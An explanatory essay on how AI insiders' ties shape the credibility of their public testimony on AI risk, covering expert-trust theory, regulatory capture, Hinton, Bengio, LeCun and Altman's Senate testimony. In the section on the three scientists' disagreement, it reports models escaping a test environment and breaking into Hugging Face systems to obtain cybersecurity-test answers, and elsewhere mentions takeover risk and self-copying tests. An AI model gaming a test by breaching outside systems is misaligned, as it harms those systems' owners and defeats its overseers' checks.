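# How industry insiders' backgrounds shape their roles in public debate on AI risk and regulation

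## Who industry insiders are and how their testimony is judged

People from the artificial intelligence (AI) industry play a large part in public debate about the technology's risks, from displacing workers to escaping human control, and about what governments should do. Founders of AI companies have testified to the US Senate, investors have advised the White House, technology entrepreneurs have held posts in the British government, and researchers have resigned from laboratories to warn about them. Their experience gives them knowledge few others have, but it also comes with shares, salaries, friendships and career plans, and listeners may reasonably wonder how far these shape what they say.

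An insider is someone who founds, leads, finances or works at a company that builds AI, or who recently did. An outsider takes part in the debate without such a tie, for example as an independent academic, an official, a campaigner or a member of a group that AI affects. Many of the best-known insiders come from frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models.

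Having no tie to an AI company removes one reason to doubt a person's testimony, but outsiders have interests of their own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, lists schools and universities, health care, financial services, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose economic position AI threatens. A lawyer who wants to restrict automated legal advice may be right about its dangers but also has fees to protect.

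### Positions, ties and public roles

An insider's position affects what they see and what they could lose. Founders usually know their company's plans and finances well and often hold much of their wealth in its shares, but they may not have done technical work for years. Executives who joined later have similar knowledge but usually a smaller stake. Investors can compare the plans of many companies but seldom watch an experiment. Because they invest in several companies, a rule that hurts one holding may help another. Researchers see training runs and test results firsthand, though often for only one part of a system. Part of their pay may be unvested equity, meaning promised shares that they lose if they leave before a set date.

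The timing of an insider's tie to a company also matters. A current employee has the freshest information and the most to lose by disclosing it. A former employee can speak more freely, but may still hold shares or have a duty of confidentiality, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly because the field changes month by month. Audiences most easily miss a tie that is about to begin. An official who hopes to join a lab next year has no company title to disclose, but already has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

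These people also speak in different capacities. A commentator gives interviews, writes essays or signs open letters, and faces no formal questioning. A legislative witness is chosen by lawmakers and has to answer their questions. A company representative's audience knows that the representative is arguing the employer's case, but may learn little about his or her private views. A campaigner works to pass or defeat a particular measure and may spend money on it. An appointed adviser is less visible than any of them but often has more influence, because advisers see proposals before the public does and can change the wording. For that reason, governments often ask advisers to disclose their holdings or to step back from decisions in which they have a personal interest. One person can fill several of these roles in the same year.

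The make-up of an advisory body can matter as much as the honesty of its members. As Moritz von Knebel recounts in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI had four ethicists among its 52 members. Its guidelines won praise worldwide but left out proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Critics accused the group of "ethics washing".

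### Knowing the truth and saying it

When an insider gives a warning or reassurance, listeners have to judge whether the insider is in a position to know and whether they will say what they know. For example, a junior engineer may be frank but have no idea how a model will affect elections. A chief executive may keep quiet about an alarming test result until after a share sale.

Social psychologists call the two suspicions knowledge bias and reporting bias. Knowledge bias is a listener's belief that a speaker's background has kept them from knowing the whole truth. Reporting bias is a listener's belief that the speaker knows the truth but has reasons not to say it. In her 1978 thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, Wendy Wood built on the persuasion experiments behind these terms and traced each suspicion to either the speaker or the speaker's situation.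 A listener may suspect knowledge bias because of the speaker's past affiliation, or because the speaker had access to only limited information. They may suspect reporting bias because the speaker has a trait such as extreme politeness, or is addressing an audience with known opinions. Of the two suspicions, only reporting bias implies that the speaker is insincere. Both terms describe what the listener believes, which may be mistaken.

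In Wood's account of these suspicions, the listener forms an expectation from what they know of the speaker before the speaker says anything. After hearing the message, the listener asks why the speaker took that position. If the listener could have predicted the position from the speaker's background or audience, those are enough to explain it, and the listener learns little about the world from the message. If the speaker says the opposite, the facts become the more likely explanation.

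This is why people tend to give extra weight to a statement against interest, a claim that would lose the speaker money, position or allies if believed. Wood noted that studies had not always found this effect. She also predicted that it would not occur when the speaker's position was very far from the listener's, because the listener would then refuse to accept that the facts explained it.

Testimony about AI is also hard to judge because people disagree about where the speaker's interest lies. A lab founder's warning that AI is dangerous may seem to talk down the product, but it can also advertise how powerful the product is, or support rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Critics have made that charge against Anthropic in particular.

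### Choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

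Arguments are of limited help to a layperson, because only an expert can check many of the premises. But if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows the subject better. Goldman thought this method delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. His caution seems relevant to founders, who regularly present to investors.

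Interests are easier for a layperson to find out about. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not show that anyone lied, because companies may have sponsored research on their most promising drugs and, as Goldman stressed, interests can distort sincere opinions. He worried more about a bias shared by a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding. If everyone in AI research gains when the public thinks AI is very important, comparing one AI researcher with another will not reveal this bias.

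Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. His example was an eclipse, which few people can predict but everyone in the right town can see on the day if it happens. Some insiders' predictions about AI can be checked in the same way, such as a forecast of next year's test scores. A forecast of human extinction can't be checked in time to be useful, and a forecast that a bill would ruin the industry can never be checked if the bill fails.

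The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that trying to settle the question for oneself is extremely unpromising, but doubts that laypeople in such cases can reliably reach a better justified judgment.

### An invented example

Goldman used probability theory to work out how far an expert's opinion should move a listener, and the same reasoning applies to an insider's warning. What matters is how much more likely the speaker is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it is not. Let *p* be the listener's estimate before the warning, *a* the probability that the speaker would warn if the danger is real, and *b* the probability that the speaker would warn if it is not. The estimate after the warning is then

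*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and then hears one of three speakers warn about it. All the numbers are invented.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 14% |
| Loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | about 53% |
| Sincere, but cannot tell whether the danger is real | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |

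For the speaker who profits from alarm, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, divided by 0.09 + (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.63, or about 14%. The warning moves the listener only slightly, because this speaker would probably have given it anyway. The speaker who loses by warning stays silent half the time when the danger is real, but a warning from them moves the listener far more because they rarely raise a false alarm. The third speaker is honest, but the listener learns nothing from them.

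Listeners can also learn from silence. If the speaker who profits from alarm says nothing, the estimate falls from 10% to about 3%. If the speaker who loses by warning says nothing, it falls only to 5–6%, since that speaker had a reason to keep quiet anyway.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to determine. Two people who hear a founder give the same warning may disagree about whether the founder profits from alarm or loses by it. One will end up near 14% and the other near 53%, and they can't tell from the warning itself which of them is right.

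How much a second warning adds depends on whether the speaker reached it independently. Suppose a second person who loses by warning, with the same probabilities, joins the first. If the two reached their views independently, the estimate rises from 53% to about 92%. If the second would repeat the first's opinion just as readily whether it was true or false, the estimate stays at 53%, and even fifty such followers would not change it. Goldman proved this general point to show that a layperson cannot simply count experts. It matters for open letters by colleagues from one company, who may have read the same internal documents and persuaded each other.

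David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle behind it is not true in general. Even on Goldman's account, agreement adds weight when the second person would have caught at least some of the first person's errors. A colleague's signature therefore adds more weight if they checked the claim than if they signed out of loyalty, though readers of the letter usually cannot tell which they did.

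### Different kinds of expertise

A sincere speaker who cannot tell whether a danger is real adds nothing, so it matters what an insider's experience has taught them. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans separated contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work. An *American Scientist* review of their later book described interactional expertise as the ability to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk". The model case was Collins himself, who studied physicists searching for gravitational waves until he could discuss their subject in a way that passed for expertise, though he could not run their experiments or work through their mathematics.

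A researcher who trains models has contributory expertise in training models. An investor who has spent years questioning such researchers may have interactional expertise, which can be enough to explain the technology to a minister. Many executives fall somewhere between, with what Collins and Evans called referred expertise. Managers of large scientific projects seldom have contributory expertise in every field they oversee, but if they once had it in a related field, they know what contributing involves.

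They held that scientists have no special expertise on technical questions outside their own specialism, and should count as ordinary citizens there. They also held that people without credentials can have expertise. After fallout from Chernobyl contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in northern England, government scientists were reluctant to listen to local sheep farmers. Yet the farmers knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, and in some respects knew more than the scientists. By the same reasoning, a nurse who uses an AI system on a ward every day may know things about its failures that its developers do not.

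Collins and Evans also observed that the scientists closest to a dispute are slow to become certain because they keep hearing the counterarguments. In the short term, the most certain people are other scientists one step removed, who get a condensed version of the dispute. Collins and Evans drew their evidence from fields such as physics, and some AI researchers are very certain. This pattern is still a reason to be careful when an executive or investor describes a research finding with more confidence than the people who produced it.

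Building a model, forecasting its effects and designing a law to govern it take different skills. An engineer can say with authority what a safety test measured, but whether the model will raise unemployment is partly a question for labour economists, and how a court would read the word "reasonable" in a statute is one for lawyers. The skills overlap in places, since nobody can write a sensible requirement to test models without knowing what the tests can detect. Still, an engineer's evidence about the test deserves more weight than their opinion on which agency should enforce the requirement, and public hearings tend not to separate the two.

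### Regulatory capture and the revolving door

Governments need insiders' knowledge, and this can give an industry one of its main ways to shape its own regulation. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The usual explanation is that each company has much more at stake in a rule than each voter does, so companies put more effort into influencing it.

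Capture can occur without bribery or even bad faith. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls industry participation an important part of the policy process, and reserves the term "capture" for cases in which industry turns regulation towards private over public welfare. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (Goanta, Aletras and colleagues, 2023) warns of capture by the most visible voices in both companies and universities, whose views might not represent those of most researchers. It also reports that businesses and business associations sent 52% of the 303 responses to the European Commission's 2021 consultation on its proposed AI Act, while academic or research institutions sent 6%.

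Sincere campaigners can help an industry without meaning to. The "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory is named after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists on principle and bootleggers because they profited. R Street, an American free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison explains how a sincere warning could protect large companies from competitors, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true.

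Dickinson gives three reasons why AI is prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know much more than their regulators. Agencies struggle to hire specialists because companies can pay them more, and even an agency with good engineers would not know how a company adjusts its systems in use or weighs one risk against another. Officials therefore ask the company, which creates the danger von Knebel calls information capture, in which firms swamp a regulator with complex material or share only the part that suits them. The brief distinguishes this from material capture, through donations or job offers, and from cultural capture, in which regulators come to see industry figures as members of their own group or defer to their status.

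Dickinson's main case is California's consumer privacy law of 2018. A wealthy property developer had financed a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights, and state legislators rushed through their own law to pre-empt it, relying partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. The resulting law had vague definitions and exceptions that favoured the industry. Dickinson grants that it still meaningfully expanded users' rights, and does not claim that anyone acted in bad faith.

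Dickinson concludes from cases like this that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence. The risk of capture is not enough to support that conclusion, since an industry can also use its influence to prevent or remove rules. Von Knebel's examples of capture include the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 repeal of rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. The commission's chairman at the time had been a lawyer for the telecommunications company Verizon.

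Regulatory capture is harder to measure than to describe. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper from the AI Accountability Lab in Ireland, compared 100 articles against a list of 27 patterns of corporate influence. The articles dated from around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases that fitted a pattern. This is evidence that the reported conduct was common around those events, but such a count cannot show how often the conduct changed a rule.

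The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industry that government oversees. The pressure for such moves is strong in AI because most people with current knowledge of frontier models work for the companies that build them. Von Knebel summarises mixed evidence on the effects. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would reward officials for competence and independence. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later take industry jobs become more supportive of industry in their final year in office. The usual remedy is a waiting period between the two jobs, but this limits officials' later career options and may deter some of the specialists a regulator most needs.

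## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: similar backgrounds, different conclusions

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. All three are professors who have had ties to companies. Hinton sold his start-up DNNresearch to Google in 2013 and worked there for the next ten years. Bengio co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI systems for businesses. LeCun ran AI research at Facebook, now Meta, and then founded the start-up AMI Labs. Yet Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun thinks the idea is absurd.

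### Hinton's departure from Google

The Boston television station WHDH reported that Hinton worked at Google part-time, but by 2023 he was a vice president and engineering fellow. In May of that year, aged 75, he announced that he was leaving and gave his age as one reason. According to Brown, writing for MIT's business school, the other reason was that he had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence.

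Hinton thought *The New York Times*, which broke the story, had implied that he left Google to criticise it. He denied this on Twitter, writing that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" and that the company "has acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes both remarks. He was blunter with *MIT Technology Review*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* quotes him as saying that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, but "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that".

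Insiders seldom admit so plainly why they held back. Hinton did so because he worked at Google, though he did not accuse the company of silencing him. But restraint probably doesn't fully explain his earlier silence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton had previously believed general AI was decades away, so for most of his time at Google he may have had little concern to voice.

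Hinton gave up a senior post to speak, which makes his warning look as if it went against his own interests. But he was near the end of his career and had no next employer to please, so he sacrificed much less than a 30-year-old researcher would have. His compliment to Google may have been a fair judgement, loyalty to old colleagues, or both.

Hinton now puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. In News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, an Austrian report of a press conversation, he places himself between deniers who say zero and prophets of doom who say 99%. He uses this rough estimate to convey that the possibility is serious, but that people will probably be fine if they do the right things. He thinks one of those things is to make AI companies seek approval for their products, as drug makers do. In October 2026, he and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international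 regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

He has become more critical of the companies. In a *Guardian* interview that the Hungarian site Portfolio summarised in *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026), he said that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk know the risks and care only about money. He named nobody at Google. He also said he felt a duty to sacrifice his professional reputation, if necessary, to draw attention to the dangers.

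In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback while he worked at OpenAI, and he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. He told the audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Hinton said that week that he had been the one scaring people, by telling them AI might become smarter than humans within 10 years, and that hearing Christiano talk of 18 months was "terrifying". Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) adds that Hinton planned to tell European Union leaders about it that Friday.

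Hinton was repeating a rough estimate from another insider, Christiano. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano told the audience he had no mathematical model and that any figure expressed a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. A politician who hears the short timeline from both men is mostly hearing one person's estimate, unless Hinton checked Christiano's reasoning himself, which he is better able to do than most people.

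### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio changed his mind about AI risk after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when he realized that the field was much further along than he had assumed. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he criticizes himself for having played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe. He says this was "motivated reasoning": he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, so he told himself that the risks were remote and that somebody else would fix them in time.

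Bengio confesses to protecting work he loved and his belief that it was good. Money hardly figures in his account, and a register of financial interests would list neither motive. If he is right about himself, contented university researchers deserve some of the same suspicion as those in companies. The same reasoning can also apply to people who warn about AI. Bengio says he has devoted his life since then to reducing its risks, and anyone who has done that would find it painful to conclude that there was never much danger.

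Bengio's main official role is chairing the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The British government commissioned it, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The first edition appeared in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, the International AI Safety Report (2026), and its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

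The report recommends no specific policies, and Bengio tries to keep his own recommendations separate from it. In Transformer's interview *The ball is in policymakers' hands* (2026), he spoke as a researcher, not as the report's chair, when he argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. That distinction is hard for an audience to keep in mind. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had acted in "unacceptably dangerous ways" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The same month he told AFP (2026) that "we're losing control". Readers may fairly ask whether someone who says this can also weigh the evidence impartially. The best reassurance is probably that many other people helped write and review the report, and they could object if he did not.

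In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the system it is developing as an AI that monitors, evaluates and blocks other models rather than acting on its own. Bengio writes in his letter that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero in October 2026, and that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

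LawZero has no shareholders, so Bengio does not stand to get rich from alarm as a company founder might, but he still gains from it. Governments have little reason to fund LawZero unless they think the danger is real, and the letter that urges researchers to leave frontier labs also tells them that LawZero and similar groups lack "people like you".

### LeCun's objections

LeCun has held the same position throughout. In June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023). In October 2026, almost a year after he left Meta, he said in an interview that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

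Large language models learn to predict the next word in a text. LeCun argues that a system trained this way imitates the structure of language without knowing facts, has no lasting memory and does not learn from new experience. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* sets out this argument, along with his view that intelligence starts with action rather than words. He accepts that language models are useful, especially for writing code, but does not think they will ever reach human-level intelligence. He wants to build "world models" instead, which learn from video and sensors to predict the consequences of actions. His own design, JEPA, forms an internal representation of its surroundings, as Alliancy explained in *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026).

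At a press conference in Seoul in October 2026, which Park (2026) covered for the Korean site iNews24, LeCun explained why he does not fear AI. He said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over because progress comes gradually and in many fields. He also argued that developers can adjust language models so that they do not give dangerous answers, and that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

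The limits of language models bear only on how soon AI will be dangerous. They give no reason to think that a human-level system of another kind, which LeCun hopes to build, would be safe. AMI Labs says its systems will be controllable. LeCun's long-term reassurance therefore depends on claims about gradual progress and good engineering, which need separate evidence.

LeCun has also questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. In October 2023 he wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were lobbying for regulatory capture, and that if they succeeded a few companies would control AI. Rules against open release would have hurt his employer, Meta, which was then releasing its Llama models for anyone to download. In later posts reported by The Decoder, he said that Amodei, who warns about AI while building it, must be either dishonest or suffering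 from a "huge superiority complex". In May 2026 he advised people not to listen to chief executives about jobs, because they "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Fortune, 2026).

This last charge seems to conflict with what LeCun told Forlini in October, that executives' talk of extinction was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be true if the talk impresses investors and frightens everyone else. But LeCun has not shown that the executives are insincere, and he also calls Amodei "deluded", which would mean that Amodei believes the warnings.

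By the time he said these things, LeCun had his own AI company to promote, AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In a lecture at Brown University (2026), he said that the AI industry had bet hundreds of billions of dollars on language models reaching human-level intelligence, and that this was "complete BS". That may be a sound technical judgement, but it also supports the case for investing in AMI Labs.

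### Money, technical judgement and power

The timing of the three men's career changes is evidence against the simple financial explanation of their disagreement, in which each man says what his current project needs. Bengio changed his opinions about two years before he founded LawZero, and LeCun kept his when he left Meta for a start-up. Only Hinton changed his job and what he said at the same time, and he explained the link himself.

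A subtler influence is still possible. LawZero's funding could make it harder for Bengio to change his mind again, and AMI Labs' funding could do the same to LeCun. LeCun's consistency is also less impressive than it looks. Meta gave him a reason to dismiss talk of extinction, and AMI Labs does too, so dismissing it would not have harmed his interests much at any time since 2023.

Differences in technical judgement fit the record better. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed when language models turned out to be more capable than they had expected. LeCun thought the same models were the wrong kind of machine. Later developments have made his view harder to defend. In Seoul he said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge humans already have, but he made an exception for mathematics and software.

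That is a big exception, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. In his second lecture, Christiano said that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He said machine learning is similar enough to see the same kind of gains, although it is messier and needs more computing power. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the argument. If Christiano is right, language models could help produce human-level AI without reaching that level themselves, by speeding up the research, perhaps along the route LeCun recommends. LeCun's list of their limits doesn't address this possibility.

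The three also disagree about how hard AI is to control, and they have argued about the same incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had acted "against instructions". LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the test environment was "leaky and horribly designed". Hinton compared the incident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

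Bengio and LeCun may both be partly right. The agents pursued the goal they had been given, a good score, by means their developers had tried to prevent. LeCun considers this a security failure with a known kind of fix, while Bengio sees it as a warning because he expects more capable agents to keep finding security holes. The incident alone can't settle the disagreement, but a few years of better test environments might, by showing whether the escapes stop.

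All three men fear the concentration of power, so their views about power only partly explain their disagreement. LeCun worries that regulation will hand AI to a few companies. Bengio told Transformer that the media neglect the danger of AI monopolies, and of politicians using the technology against their opponents. Hinton plainly does not trust the people who run the companies. As a remedy, LeCun wants the technology to stay open, while Hinton and Bengio want governments to control its most powerful forms. They split the same way over California's 2024 safety bill. These differences explain much about which laws each man supports, but they are little evidence of how likely extinction is. Someone could consistently think the danger is real and still fear a licensing system more.

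### Whether inventors are good forecasters

Journalists call all three men "godfathers of AI", and often treat the title as a reason to believe a forecast. In WBUR's *The 'Godfather of AI' says we can't afford to get it wrong* (2025), the host told Hinton that she wanted to understand his work first, so that listeners could take his predictions "with much greater seriousness". Observer wrote that LeCun's criticisms of language models "carry weight" coming from him, then named him as one of the godfathers. The men who share the title have reached opposite conclusions, so readers can't use it to choose between them. Surveys of AI researchers are also a better guide to opinion in the field than a two-to-one split among three prizewinners.

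Politicians use the scientists' standing in a similar way. Senator Bernie Sanders had Hinton address a briefing for US senators in September 2026. Two months later Hinton spoke to EU leaders in Dublin, alongside Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing Politico, reported that a senior European official said the leaders would not pretend to be experts on AI. The invitation did not guarantee much influence. Latvia's prime minister said on arrival that there were far more important things to discuss, and the conversation soon turned to Ukraine.

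Hinton seems to have been more careful about his authority than some of his hosts. Ireland's premier, Micheál Martin, said Hinton had made it very clear that he was "a scientist, not a policy expert", McCurry reported in *AI should be for benefit rather than 'ruination' of mankind*. Hinton still went on to argue strongly for global regulation.

There is a reasonable case for listening to inventors. Hinton told WBUR that when he began working on neural networks, most computer scientists thought they were nonsense and could never learn anything complicated. He was right to disagree, and that record is relevant now because the current debate is partly about what neural networks can learn. But Bengio and LeCun share the same record, so it doesn't help people decide which of the three to believe.

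His record on other questions is mixed. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years, and he now admits that this was premature, according to the Greek site Newsbeast. The technical half of the forecast has held up fairly well, since regulators have approved more than 250 AI applications for reading medical images. But the forecast did not account for the fact that radiologists also talk to patients and help decide on treatment. On general AI he made the opposite mistake, expecting slower progress than there was. Two errors are too few to show a bias, but they suggest that knowing how a technology works is different from knowing when it will arrive or what people will do with it.

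Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, goes much further. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, as the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika reported, and that the 10% figure was not based on research. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang is right that a Nobel laureate's guess is not a measurement. Hinton replied that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before, and that this also undermines Huang's claim that there was virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. He added that people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. He also pointed out that Nvidia profits from rapid AI development.

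The bus comparison is a fair point about how to act under uncertainty, but it depends on the 10% being roughly right. Part of that estimate concerns whether AI systems will surpass people and resist control, and on this question the opinions of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all deserve considerable weight. The rest concerns whether companies and governments will react in time, and on that question Collins and Evans would count all three as ordinary citizens. LeCun applies a similar rule to jobs when he tells people to listen to economists, but he does not always follow it. He has also said that AI won't eliminate 20% of jobs, as Axios reported in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

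Hinton and LeCun have both made near-term forecasts. Hinton told the *Guardian* that an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, such as an attack that causes severe power cuts or stops the financial system for a week, could happen in 2026 or 2027. LeCun said in June 2026 that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for very powerful AI, in 2027. LeCun's forecast is easier to test, because Hinton said only that such an accident could happen, and he would not be proved wrong if none had happened by the end of 2027.

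## Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate, 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, who co-founded and runs OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI models, including his own company's. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was less than six months old. Five months after the hearing, LeCun accused Altman of lobbying for regulatory capture. In 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that a European-style system of government approval would be "disastrous".

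### The proposal for a licensing agency

The 2023 hearing took place before a Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened it by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read in a clone of his voice. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had to act on AI before the threats became real, and several colleagues repeated the point.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the transcript, published as the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed that models pass specific safety tests before release, such as tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet.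 Independent experts would check the results, so that the public did not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that computing power would be the easiest way to set the regulatory threshold, although the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to base the threshold on what a model could do, and offhand suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents. He wanted start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers to face lighter rules.

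When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so much, Altman replied that he was thinking of models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not current ones. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. His reply does not fit neatly with what he had told Senator Josh Hawley earlier, that existing models' power to manipulate people was one of his greatest concerns. Depending on how Congress wrote the threshold, the licence might have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, or none of the products the company then sold.

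Altman also wanted global standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He argued that the United States could lead because few companies could build such models and the chips they needed were in limited supply. He rejected the six-month pause on training that an open letter had called for that spring. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, but he thought safety standards and audits mattered more than a fixed delay. He did expect that developers would one day find something they did not understand and have to stop.

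Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", which seemed to him to go against their own interests. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence, and Altman readily agreed that an agency should be able to put a company out of business. Peter Welch, who was about to reintroduce a bill for a digital regulator, pointed out that two of the three witnesses wanted an agency.

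Hawley was more sceptical of agencies, which he said "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, warned that the companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. "I love my current job," Altman said, to laughter, and he offered to send the names of people who could do it. Kennedy had asked, and the offer was not improper, but it meant that OpenAI would be suggesting who could regulate it.

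### What Altman stood to gain

Kennedy then asked whether Altman made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Senator Cory Booker, who had met Altman before the hearing, called him "a bit of a unicorn" and invited him to explain why he had set up OpenAI as a non-profit.

Altman's answer about equity was true of direct ownership, but he later acknowledged a small indirect stake through a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran from 2014 to 2019. He was also a major investor in Helion, a nuclear fusion company. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so he could gain from the growth of AI through Helion even if he owned none of OpenAI. He linked the two companies himself in 2025, when he mentioned them together to senators and predicted a decade of "abundant intelligence and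 abundant energy".

Altman's influence also depended on OpenAI's success, and OpenAI depended on investors. Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, told the senators that the company had promised to work without needing a financial return but was now "largely beholden to Microsoft". Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI made his testimony somewhat more credible, but probably not by as much as the senators' reaction suggests.

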